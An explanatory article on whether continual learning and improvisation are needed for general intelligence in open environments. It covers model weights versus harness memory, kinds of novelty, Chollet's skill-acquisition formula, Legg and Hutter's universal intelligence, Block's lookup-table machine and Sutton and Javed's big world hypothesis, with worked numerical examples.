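# Continual learning and improvisation as requirements for general intelligence in open environments

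## What continual learning, improvisation and open environments are

Continual learning means gaining knowledge and skills from experience throughout a system's working life without losing what it learned earlier. Improvisation means finding a workable action on the spot when one has no ready method for the situation. People do both every day. Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn in one long stretch before release and then largely stop, even though the world keeps changing.

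Researchers disagree about how much continual learning and improvisation matter. Many hold that a system must keep learning and cope with situations nobody prepared it for to count as generally intelligent, meaning able to handle about the range of tasks that people handle. Others reply that a fixed system with enough knowledge and good notes can do the same work. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records both views. On the first, a model in use is a snapshot of the world at the time of training, and it drifts out of date. On the second, continual learning is a matter of engineering, and a system with enough computing power, stored records and room for input will end up looking just like a system that learns. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "learning", "open" and "requirement" in different senses.

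### Training and use

Most of the systems in dispute are built around large language models, which are programs that produce text or computer code piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it. Such a model is a neural network, a huge collection of simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity in one unit affects the next. The weights start out random. During training, the developer runs the network on an enormous quantity of text, repeatedly comparing its guess about the next word with the actual word and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds of training replace the text with other signals, such as people's ratings of the model's answers or a check on whether its code runs. By the end, the weights encode knowledge of grammar, chemistry, bookkeeping and much else, spread across the whole network.

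A model's weights normally stay fixed during deployment, the period when the trained model is in use. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change them, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI. The article gives two reasons for keeping the weights fixed. Training a network on something new tends to destroy abilities it already had, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. And if every user's feedback changed the weights, malicious users could quickly teach the model to be racist. So developers save up their changes, train the model again, and release a new version.

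A model can use a letter that arrived this morning if someone puts it into the model's context, which is the text and other input the model can read while it produces its next output. The context also holds the user's question, the conversation so far and any standing instructions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, by now an old model, could take in about 25 novels' worth of text. Models often do a task better because of something in the context. For example, a model that is shown three invoices a clerk has filled in correctly will probably fill in the fourth the same way. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

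A model loses its context when the session ends. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described this problem in a blog post quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*. Agents (models that take a series of actions towards a goal) work in separate sessions, and each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". The usual remedy is external memory, meaning notes, files or records that a model writes and can read again later. When a chatbot seems to remember a user's allergy from last month, the software has stored the fact in a separate database and put it back into the context. Transformer compares this with the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his skin.

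The software that fetches those notes is called the harness. It surrounds a model, feeds it observations, stores its state and carries out its actions. A model on its own only produces output. If that output is a command to run a test, the harness runs the test and pastes the result into the context, and the model continues from there. Hou and colleagues divide the contents of a harness into memory, skills (tools and pieces of code that the model can call on) and protocols (standing rules and formats).

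A harness also makes up for particular weaknesses. Engineers at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared its context limit, so they had the harness clear the context and start afresh. Such fixes rest on assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. Claims about what "the AI" can or cannot do are therefore usually about a model and a harness together.

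The common remark that AI systems stop learning after training is therefore ambiguous. It is normally true of the weights, but it may well be false of the whole system of model, memory and harness. One of the main disputes is whether notes can replace changes to the weights. Hou and colleagues add that a system counts as the learner only if revisions to its notes or rules come out of its own experience, so when a programmer keeps revising a file of rules and the system gets better as a result, the programmer did the learning.

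### Chess and the first month in an office

Chess is the standard example of a closed environment. It has 64 squares, six kinds of piece and a few pages of rules, and both players know from the start that the aim is checkmate. There are too many possible games to list, but they all follow from rules fixed in advance, so a player could in principle prepare for all of them. DARPA's *SAIL-ON*, the web page of a completed research programme at the US military's research agency, uses chess and Go as examples of tasks with rigid rules. It contrasts them with the surprise moves by adversaries, changes in the weather and unfamiliar ground that soldiers face.

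An office can illustrate an open environment as well as a battlefield can. Suppose a woman joins a firm's accounts department to pay suppliers' invoices, and a colleague shows her how on the first morning. Nobody could list everything that will come up in the next month. The colleague forgot to mention some suppliers, and the manager wants to see any invoice above a certain sum but has never written that down. In the second week, the firm switches to new accounting software. In the third, a large customer goes bankrupt, and the manager asks her to sort it out.

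An open environment is a setting that may change and whose objects, rules and goals nobody can list in full beforehand. Schneider, Wei and colleagues, a group based mainly at Tufts University, add that what newly appears in an open world can contradict what an agent had understood about it. A newcomer to such a setting may therefore have to give up some of what she learned on the first morning, as well as learn new things.

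An environment's size has little to do with its openness. Chess is closed, even though it has far more positions than an accounts department has suppliers. Openness also comes in degrees and depends on where one draws the boundary of the task. Copying figures from a standard form into a standard table is nearly closed, even in an office where everything else keeps changing. A system's success on such narrow tasks is therefore not much evidence of how it would handle a full month of the office's work.

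### New content, changed rules, unknown goals

Novelty here means a difference between the present situation and everything the system was trained on or designed for, so it depends on the system as well as the situation. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes an agent whose world model sets the maximum range of missiles at 50 kilometres, and which then encounters one that flies 51. That missile is strictly new to the agent, but small variations like this are to be expected. Since everything in the real world is new in this strict sense, the more useful test is whether the difference calls for a different action.

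The same change can be new to one system and make no difference to another. *NovelGym* (2024), a software toolkit for testing agents in simulated worlds, gives the example of a room whose layout is flipped. An agent that relies on a fixed map will struggle, while one that steers by a laser range-finder may be unaffected. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, object that defining novelty by an agent's experience makes agents hard to compare, since two agents face the "same" novelty only if their pasts are identical. They instead define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of which agent is in them. This definition is convenient for designing tests, but it cannot show how well prepared a particular system was, which is often uncertain for a language model trained on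 a large part of the world's public text.

Kinds of novelty also differ in what has changed. In the mildest case, the content is new but the rules are known, as with an invoice from a supplier the clerk has never dealt with or a chess position that has never come up before. Closed environments produce this kind of novelty endlessly, so handling it well doesn't prove that an agent can handle an open environment.

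Changed rules are harder, because old knowledge is now misleading. After the switch of software, for example, the key that used to save an entry deletes it. In the notation *NovelGym* uses, τ(*s*, *a*) is what follows when an agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The rules have changed if the new τ′(*s*, *a*) differs from the old τ(*s*, *a*) for at least one state and action. Molineaux and colleagues likewise separate changes to an environment's dynamics from changes to the scenarios that arise in it, such as the starting positions, though they count a new way of scoring performance as a scenario change.

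Scoring deserves a place of its own, because sometimes the agent does not know what would count as success. The manager who said "sort it out" did not say whether she wanted the money back, the customer kept or the file closed. The purest example is the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test made up of small abstract games on a coloured grid. The player gets a handful of possible actions and no instructions. Nobody says what the objects do, or even what winning would be, and the player has to work out both by trying things. (The classification in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* has a level called "goals" too, but there the word refers to what other agents want, for instance an enemy that starts pursuing something different. A clerk may know exactly what the bankrupt customer is after and still have no idea what her manager expects of her.)

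### Day one and day thirty

Improvisation is using general knowledge to handle a problem you have no method for. For example, a new clerk tries to pay a supplier on her first day, and the software rejects the payment. The colleague who would know why is out, and the payment is due at noon. She restarts the program and retypes the entry, then notices that the supplier's name has an apostrophe in it. She enters the supplier by account number instead, and the payment goes through. She knew about computers in general and how forms tend to go wrong, but she had no method for this fault.

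On day thirty, a different supplier's payment fails in the same way, and she gets it through in under a minute because she has learned how. We can judge her improvisation from a single morning, since all that matters is whether she found something that worked in time. To judge her learning, we have to compare her performance on two dates and check that the improvement came from what happened in between. A clerk who was already that quick on day one has learned nothing about apostrophes by day thirty.

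Continual learning and improvisation can each happen without the other. If the clerk had found her way round the fault, told nobody, and forgotten it by the weekend, she would still have improvised, but she would have been just as slow the next time. A language model without external memory likewise retains nothing from a session once it ends. Hou and colleagues count a change as continual learning only if it persists. A model that uses extra computation to answer a hard question better has not learned continually if the system is the same afterwards. Conversely, a clerk who enters forty ordinary invoices a day gets faster through repetition, even if she never meets a problem she has no method for.

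Ted Senator, the DARPA official behind SAIL-ON, described a sequence of steps that connects improvisation and continual learning. According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA introduces SAIL-ON program*, he said an AI system must recognise that the world has changed, characterise how it has changed, and adapt its response. Those steps make up most or all of improvisation. Learning begins at the last step, which is for the system "to update its model of the world" (DARPA, 2019).

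In practice, continual learning and improvisation overlap. If the clerk had struggled with the software for three hours, what she found out in the first hour would have helped her in the third, so she would have been learning on a small scale while improvising. The games in *ARC-AGI-3* are designed to mix the two in the same way. Each has at least six levels, and the later ones require the player to combine things learned in the earlier ones. How long a lesson has to last to count as continual learning depends on the work. An hour may be enough for a game, but a job requires lessons to last for months. It also requires old skills to survive, so a clerk who masters the new software must still be able to read an invoice.

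### What "requirement" can mean

People who call continual learning or improvisation a requirement for general intelligence may be making any of three claims.

The requirement to keep learning can be part of the definition of general intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that standard, a system that could not learn new skills would not be AGI, no matter how many it already had. However well it performed, it would not be evidence against the requirement. Anyone who rejects the requirement has to argue against the definition.

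It can also be a claim about what broad competence takes in practice. Hou and colleagues write that a general intelligence must operate in open environments, where the state of the world and the demands of the work keep changing, and they infer that it must keep updating its knowledge and skills. If a system with fixed weights, relying only on its context, handled a year of changing work as well as a good employee, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

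The claim can also be about economic value. According to Transformer, people are worth employing in large part because they gradually build up knowledge, which suggests that an AI system unable to do so will be worth much less to an employer than its existing knowledge would indicate. But usefulness is not the same as generality. A pocket calculator is useful but not general, and a very general system could cost more to run than the staff it was meant to replace.

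The definitional reading underlies AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 argument that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system gains new skills. Two other arguments rely on the practical reading. One is that the world is too large for anyone to learn in advance, which supports continual learning. The other is that nobody can foresee some problems, which supports improvisation. The argument that workers are useful because they learn on the job is economic. Those who think a fixed model with a good memory is enough deny the practical and economic claims. They can ignore the definition, or accept it and say that a system has learned if it keeps good notes and does better because of them.

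## Intelligence defined as the ability to learn new skills

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system gains new skills, and treats skill as the product of intelligence. The definition rests on a difference in how people and programs can come to have the same skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a grandmaster must have learned it, and the ability to learn chess is also useful for learning many other things. A chess program may play equally well using methods that don't help it learn anything else.

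### How to buy skill

Chollet objects that AI researchers keep measuring skill at particular tasks, even though a developer can "buy" as much skill as she likes, for example with prior knowledge, without making her system any better at learning. If she solves an IQ puzzle and writes a program that outputs the answer, the intelligence is hers, and the program is "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" that hold a mathematician's proof.

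A developer can also make a program skilled at a task by giving it large amounts of data. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. In the extreme case, a developer could store recorded game situations with a good move for each, and have the program copy the move from the situation most similar to the current one. With unlimited data, such a program could master any video game, but it would still fail in situations the data did not cover.

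### The formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks, taking account of priors, experience and generalization difficulty. With most of the subscripts removed, his formula is:

*I* = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ *p*(*C*) · GD / (P + E) ]

θ is the skill level that counts as good enough at a task, and ω is the value we place on reaching it. *C* is a curriculum, or one possible course of training, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system that reaches θ half the time loses about half the credit.

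The other three terms rely on a measure from computer science called algorithmic complexity. The complexity H(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x*, and H(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* given *y* as input. Let *S* be the shortest program that does the task well enough.

Priors, P, are the share of *S* that the system contains before training: P = [H(*S*) − H(*S* | starting system)] / H(*S*). P is 0 for a system that starts with no relevant knowledge and 1 for one that starts with the whole solution. Knowledge of other subjects hardly raises P.

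Experience, E, is the relevant new information the system receives during training, again as a fraction of H(*S*). It is calculated by adding up how much the latest data at each step could reduce what the system still lacks. Reviewing what the system has already absorbed adds nothing. If a slow learner needs to see the same thing fifty times, it counts fifty times, so E can rise far above 1.

Generalization difficulty, GD, is the share of *S* that the system could not get from its starting knowledge together with the shortest program that would have been perfect in training. Chollet illustrates the idea with labelled points on a line. If −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true", the shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". This rule fails on a third point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A program that stored the two original points and copied the label of the nearer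 one would have got it right, but that program is longer. Preparing for the unexpected takes a longer program, and a task has high GD when the shortest program that fits past data is a poor guide to new data.

The scope is the set of tasks included in the average, and somebody has to choose it. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of towns, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest known rules of thumb. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is broad but specialised, and that the scope for measuring human-like intelligence should consist of tasks that matter to people.

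### Ten hours against ten thousand

Suppose two systems learn to process a firm's invoices equally well, one after 10 hours and the other after 10,000. For simplicity, assume that ω and θ are 1 and that each system has only one possible curriculum. Assume also that both start with a fifth of the solution (P = 0.2) and face the same generalization difficulty (GD = 0.5), and that each hour provides relevant information, new to the learner, amounting to 0.08 of the solution.

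The fast system's experience is 10 × 0.08 = 0.8, so it scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. The slow system's experience is 10,000 × 0.08 = 800, so it scores 0.5 / 800.2, or about 0.0006. The fast system is roughly 800 times as intelligent at this task, though a customer who saw only the finished invoices could not tell the two apart. Hours spent repeating what a system already knows don't add to its experience. If 9,900 of the slow system's hours had been repetition, its experience would be 8 and its score about 0.06, roughly an eighth of the fast system's.

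A third system can process the invoices perfectly as soon as it is built. Its priors are 1 and its experience is 0. It has nothing left to generalize, so its GD is 0 and its score is 0 / 1, which is zero. Chollet accepts that a system that can do the task from the start "would score poorly", because he holds that intelligence must involve learning.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because no program can compute algorithmic complexity in general. Chollet therefore designed a test, the original ARC, that keeps priors and experience roughly equal across test-takers. Its puzzles give an average of 3.3 worked examples each and assume only what he takes to be inborn human knowledge about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. They contain no words or arrows, because people have to learn what those mean.

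The definition makes learning essential, but it doesn't require continual learning. For simplicity, Chollet resets the system to its starting state before each new task, while noting that one could extend the formula to lifelong learning. Without that extension, a system that mastered every task in ten hours and then forgot it completely would get full marks. The formula also doesn't specify where the learning happens. The system needs an internal state that changes with feedback, but that state could be a file of notes or a network's weights.

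### An agent that does not know where it is

An older definition makes no mention of learning and still ends up requiring it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

ϒ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The agent is π and the environment is μ. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's algorithmic complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can do nothing outside chess. It ranks below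 a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

The agent has to learn during its lifetime because it isn't told in advance which environment it is in and only gets evidence about this as it goes. In a game that Legg and Hutter describe, someone tosses two coins, and the player wins them by guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads nine times in ten, "one" is right only 18% of the time and "two" is right 81% of the time. No single guess is best in both games, and only the past tosses indicate which game is being played, so an agent that ignores its history must lose reward in one of them. The ideal agent, called AIXI, weighs every possible environment by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history, then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

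*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to Legg and Hutter's weighting because it relies on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence would still require learning under any weighting that gives some weight to environments that look alike at first but call for different actions.

AIXI is an awkward argument against fixed models, because an agent in this theory is formally a fixed function from its whole history to its next action. AIXI learns only in the sense that a longer history leads it to act differently. That makes it much closer to a model with fixed weights and an unlimited context than to a network that keeps retraining itself. AIXI is also impossible to build, since it would have to compute K and consider every possible future.

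The AI researcher Pei Wang bases his definition of intelligence on the limits that AIXI ignores. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes his definition as a system's capacity "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". According to *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022), "insufficient" means that the system has finite memory and processing time, must work in real time, and must be open to tasks whose content nobody specified before building it. The system adapts by using past experience to predict what is coming and by dividing its limited resources among unlimited demands. Adapting is a matter of effort more than outcome, so an intelligent system can do its best and still fail.

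Of the three definitions, Wang's comes closest to requiring continual learning, because a system whose knowledge is always insufficient never reaches a point where it can stop learning. But this makes a claim about the world part of the definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that including resource limits is either superfluous, because every real system has them, or wrong. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. This is a good objection to counting brain tissue or electricity, but a weaker one to the condition about knowledge, since their own ideal agent has to learn precisely because it starts out ignorant of its surroundings.

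### Zero out of ten for memory

A different approach is to list the abilities of an educated person and test for each. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a theory that psychologists built on a century of human test results, and made each worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

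One of the ten is long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as the ability to "continually learn new information". Sample questions require the system to name a person it met yesterday, or to lay out a balance sheet according to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Both models scored 0 out of 10. The score for on-the-spot reasoning, which is closer to improvisation, rose from 0 to 7, but GPT-5 still failed the adaptation part, which requires working out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback of "right" or "wrong".

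Under this definition, only a score of 100 signifies AGI, so a system that cannot store new memories falls short however good it is at everything else, though it could still score 90. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system should be called generally intelligent if it can retain nothing between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) attributes the problem to averaging, which lets high scores hide a very low one. With a geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), a system with nine perfect scores and a zero would score zero.

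Passing the memory questions wouldn't prove much about learning either, because, as the November 2025 essay *Continual Learning* points out, a system can store its experiences without learning from them. The essay's example of a machine without memory is a home robot that cannot recall which plants it watered last week. With a log, the robot would answer correctly, but it might still keep overwatering the same cactus.

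The zeros no longer describe current AI. Hendrycks and colleagues list scores on their website only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both old models. A chatbot whose harness keeps notes can now routinely recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation. The essay also said that continual learning showed no measurable progress on which to base a forecast, but during 2026 AI systems began to improve with practice, and they went from near zero to near the maximum score on a leading test of unfamiliar environments. A current system's score for memory would depend heavily on whether the examiner counted its notes. Reynolds presumably wouldn't count them, since he describes models as using long contexts and retrieval to "fake persistence".

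### Finding or stipulation

Chollet offers his definition as a guide for research, and denies that it is the "one true" definition or that it aims at broad consensus. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests that grew out of his paper, makes a stronger claim. Its *ARC-AGI Series* rejects the popular definition of AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work, calling it "an incorrect measure of intelligence". It argues that developers can raise a system's skill by supplying more training data or built-in knowledge. This shows that skill is poor evidence of the ability to learn, but not that "intelligence" means the ability to learn.

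In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. This seems about right. The everyday word also covers knowing a lot and reasoning well, and people who use it rarely ask how long the knowledge took to acquire.

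Usage has become even looser. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), Musser reports that researchers disagreed about the term after OpenAI said its Astra model might mean AGI had arrived or was close. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that the first large language models were already general, though not very capable, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, who championed AGI before companies adopted the term, says a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn much better. The two could therefore disagree about whether Astra is AGI even if they fully agreed on how it performs.

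Part of Chollet's case, however, is a factual claim that could prove wrong. He claimed in 2019 that the neural networks of the day generalized only locally, a little beyond their training data, though he allowed that later methods might do better. Deep Blue and OpenAI Five fit this description, but language models fit it much less well. As Musser recounts, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that such models could do things nobody had directly trained them for. So while skill at a single game is weak evidence of general ability, skill across thousands of different tasks is considerably stronger evidence, even when a developer obtained it through training data.

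### A machine that looks up every answer

Ned Block's 1981 philosophy paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* imagines a machine that behaves intelligently without learning anything. Two people could type only a finite number of different exchanges in an hour. A huge team of programmers picks out those in which one side's remarks are sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and stores them. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. According to Block, the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would chat as sensibly as Aunt Bertha.

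Block wanted to show that intelligence depends on both a system's behaviour and how the system produces it. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) similarly argues that a correct answer on an AI test doesn't show whether the method behind it was general or suited only to that test. Chollet's formula gives Block's machine a score of zero, because the machine contained the solution from the start. But Legg and Hutter would judge a giant table by its results, and they "simply do not care" how it gets them.

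The machine would even appear to learn. If someone tells it in the fifth minute that their cat is called Wilhelmina, it can use the name in the fiftieth, because the programmers stored conversations in which that happens. An hour of conversation therefore wouldn't reveal what the machine lacks. Block suggests only that what is missing "perhaps" has something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, and he doesn't claim to have proved it.

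One objection is that no table could cover an open environment. A table finished last year would contain no information about this week's news if the judge asked about it. Block replies that the machine could imitate an intelligent castaway who has heard no news for 25 years, or that the programmers could update it from time to time. The first reply is fair, since ignorance of the news is not stupidity. The second is weak if the question is whether the machine copes by itself, because the programmers would be doing the learning.

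But Block could give the stronger answer that a table can hold a sensible response to every possible report of the news without predicting which reports will come, because only finitely many fit into an hour. Similarly, for every sequence of screens and remarks a clerk in an accounts department could meet, the table could hold whatever a good learner would do after seeing that sequence. It is therefore logically possible for a table to cope with an open environment.

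Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table of conversations, would be too large to build. Block reports an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. At the same rate, a working month of 160 hours would need 10^240,000. Block replies that he needs the machine to be logically possible, not buildable, which is fair if the dispute is about the meaning of "intelligent". But the size of the table rules it out as a practical way to run an office.

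A real system has to use something far smaller than a table, so it must generalize. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) includes this in its definition, which requires a system to acquire, compress and use structure that helps it predict and act with limited energy, time and memory. A large random table doesn't qualify just because it has many states. But the structure may be "learned or evolved", so a system could acquire nearly all of it before it is used. Block's machine is a good argument that intelligence requires more than storage, but it doesn't settle whether learning has to continue during use.

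### Systems that start out knowing a great deal

Suppose a model has read the manuals and complaint forums for every accounting package on the market. It pays a supplier with an apostrophe in its name at the first attempt, a task that held up a new clerk on her first morning. Under Chollet's formula, this adds almost nothing to the model's intelligence score because it hardly had to learn, but the firm has no reason to mind. If priors covered every task that mattered, a system could do excellent work despite being very poor at learning, and defining intelligence as the ability to learn would be of little use to an employer.

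Priors (P) in the formula are always relative to a task, so a model's knowledge of a thousand accounting packages hardly counts against it on an unrelated task. On a task that nobody foresaw, P is small, and the score depends on how well the system learns. Vast priors therefore make efficient learning unnecessary only on the tasks they cover. How much they leave uncovered is an empirical question.

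Knowledge also makes learning faster, which blurs the formula's division between knowledge and the ability to learn. Someone who has used ten accounting packages can pick up the eleventh in an afternoon. Chollet tries to separate knowledge of a subject from built-in strategies for learning. He regards the strategies as intelligence itself and thinks a fair test should control for the knowledge, but he concedes that the line between them is subjective. The line is especially hard to draw for a language model, because its facts and its ways of working out new facts come from the same training and are stored in the same weights.

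The same difficulty arises with people. The clerk who solved the apostrophe problem in a morning had already spent some twenty years reading, filling in forms and restarting computers. Anyone who counts the model's training data against it ought to count those years against her too. Chollet's puzzles avoid the problem by drawing on almost nothing that either has learned. This makes the comparison fairer, but the puzzles measure how well they learn with most of their knowledge set aside, and neither will ever have to work that way.

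## The argument that the world is too large to learn in advance

Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed argue that no system can learn enough before it is put to use, because the world contains far more than any system can represent and the part that matters keeps changing. They conclude that an intelligent system must keep learning for as long as it operates. Sutton, who once taught Javed, shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Sutton objects to the phrase "continual learning" because "all learning is continual" and, he says, nobody needed the adjective until recently.

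### More world than an agent can hold

Sutton and Javed's premise, which they call the big world hypothesis, is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy or value function. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and a value function estimates how much reward will follow. They published a paper on the hypothesis in 2024, a year after Javed gave a talk about it. Amii, an Alberta research institute, summarises the talk on its page *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023).

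The world is almost certainly more complex than any agent in it. *Embedded World-Models* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2018) points out that an agent is part of its environment. To model the environment in every detail, it would have to model itself in every detail, and that self-model alone would be as big as the whole agent. But an agent can pay an invoice without an exact model of the world, so the argument also needs the premise that any approximation small enough to fit inside the agent will represent some part of the world poorly.

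Sutton and Javed argue that a small agent in a large world should spend its limited capacity on whatever it is facing now. Its position is similar to that of a driver who can carry only one sheet of paper. A map of the whole country on that sheet leaves out the side streets, and a street plan of Leeds is useless in York. She does best by redrawing the sheet as she travels, even if no road ever changes, and she has a further reason to redraw it if roads open and close.

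Chess shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from size alone. No machine could store the best move for every position, so every chess program relies on approximations that are poor in some positions. Fixed programs still beat every human player, because their errors rarely matter against people. Javed claims only that the hypothesis holds for "many problems", which leaves room for exceptions like chess. To show that it holds for a particular job, he would need evidence that a fixed system's errors on that job matter.

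Researchers can also make the hypothesis true artificially by limiting a network's size. If a network of a few hundred units has to keep adapting, the obvious remedy is a larger one. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* criticises such limits as potentially ad hoc, and instead describes a setting in which an agent of any capacity is limited because it is embedded in its environment. This preserves the claim that the world is always bigger than the agent, but it doesn't show how much a very large agent would lose if it stopped learning.

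### A target that keeps flipping

A small example shows when updating helps. A number stays at +1 for 20 steps, flips to −1 for 20 steps, flips back, and so on. At each step, an agent guesses the number, sees the right answer, and receives a penalty equal to the square of its error.

An agent that always guesses *c* is off by 1 − *c* half the time and by 1 + *c* the other half. Its mean squared error is therefore [(1 − *c*)² + (1 + *c*)²] / 2 = 1 + *c*². The best constant guess is 0, which has an error of 1 and is never right.

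A learner instead moves its guess halfway towards the answer after each step. Just after a flip, its guess is still close to the old value, so it is off by about 2 and its squared error is about 4. Its distance from the answer then halves with each step, so the squared error falls to 1, then 0.25, and so on. The total is about 5.3 for each run of 20 steps, or 0.27 a step, which is about a quarter of the squared error of the best constant guess.

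If the target flips more often, the learner has less time to reduce its error after each flip. With *n* steps between flips, its error at the start of a run settles at a value *e* that satisfies *e* = 2 − *e*/2ⁿ, because it hasn't fully reached the old target when the new one appears. The average penalty per step is then 16/(3*n*) · (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)/(1 + 2⁻ⁿ).

| Steps between flips | Best constant guess | Learner that halves its error |
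|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.60 |

When the value flips every five steps, the learner's average penalty is 1.002, so it no longer has an advantage. With still faster flips, it does worse than an agent that never learns, because it spends most of its time approaching a value that is about to change. Change therefore supports the case for continual learning only if it is slow enough for the learner to track.

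A learner that copies the last answer incurs a penalty of 4 once per run, so it breaks even at four steps instead of five. But it does badly if each answer it sees is the true value plus a random error. If that error has a variance of 1, copying adds an average of 1 to the penalty at every step, while moving halfway adds only 1/3. With 20 steps between flips, the copier averages a penalty of 1.2 per step and the halfway learner 0.6. How fast an agent should learn therefore depends on how noisy the answers are.

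Another agent beats both. It repeats the last answer until it has seen the same one 20 times, then switches sign. Without noise, it makes no errors after it has seen its first flip, and its rule never changes. The halfway learner has to keep adjusting only because it is too small to count to 20. A fixed rule that uses a record of the past can therefore do very well in a changing world if the changes follow a pattern the agent has room to represent. Sutton and Javed would reply that the real world's patterns are too large for an agent to represent.

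### Two definitions of learning without end

In 2023, David Abel and colleagues defined continual reinforcement learning as problems in which the best agents must continue learning indefinitely, according to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026).

Whether a problem qualifies depends on which agents are being compared. If the choice is between constant guesses and the halfway learner, the target that flips every 20 steps qualifies, but the one that flips every five does not. If agents that can count are also allowed, neither target qualifies, because the best agent follows a fixed rule. The definition makes the claim precise, but someone still has to show that a task such as office work qualifies for the systems that could be built to do it.

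Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, ask instead whether an environment keeps offering useful information. They study bandits, which are simplified problems named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward that depends on unknown facts, θ, and on chance. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that an agent needs to reach it:

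*B*(ρ) = the minimum of I(θ; *A*) over all ways of choosing *A* with expected reward of at least ρ

The mutual information I(θ; *A*) measures how much the choice of action *A* reveals about θ. If an agent can get a good reward without knowing anything about θ, the bit-equivalent of that reward is zero. Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow at least in proportion to time, which means that agent always has more useful facts to learn.

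A row of ten slot machines isn't open-ended. Naming the best of ten takes at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so no reward level can require more information than that. An agent could keep measuring each machine's payout to more decimal places, but the extra information wouldn't improve its choice. An infinite row of unrelated machines isn't open-ended either. The bit-equivalent can grow without limit, but only as fast as the logarithm of time, because learning about one machine reveals nothing about the others.

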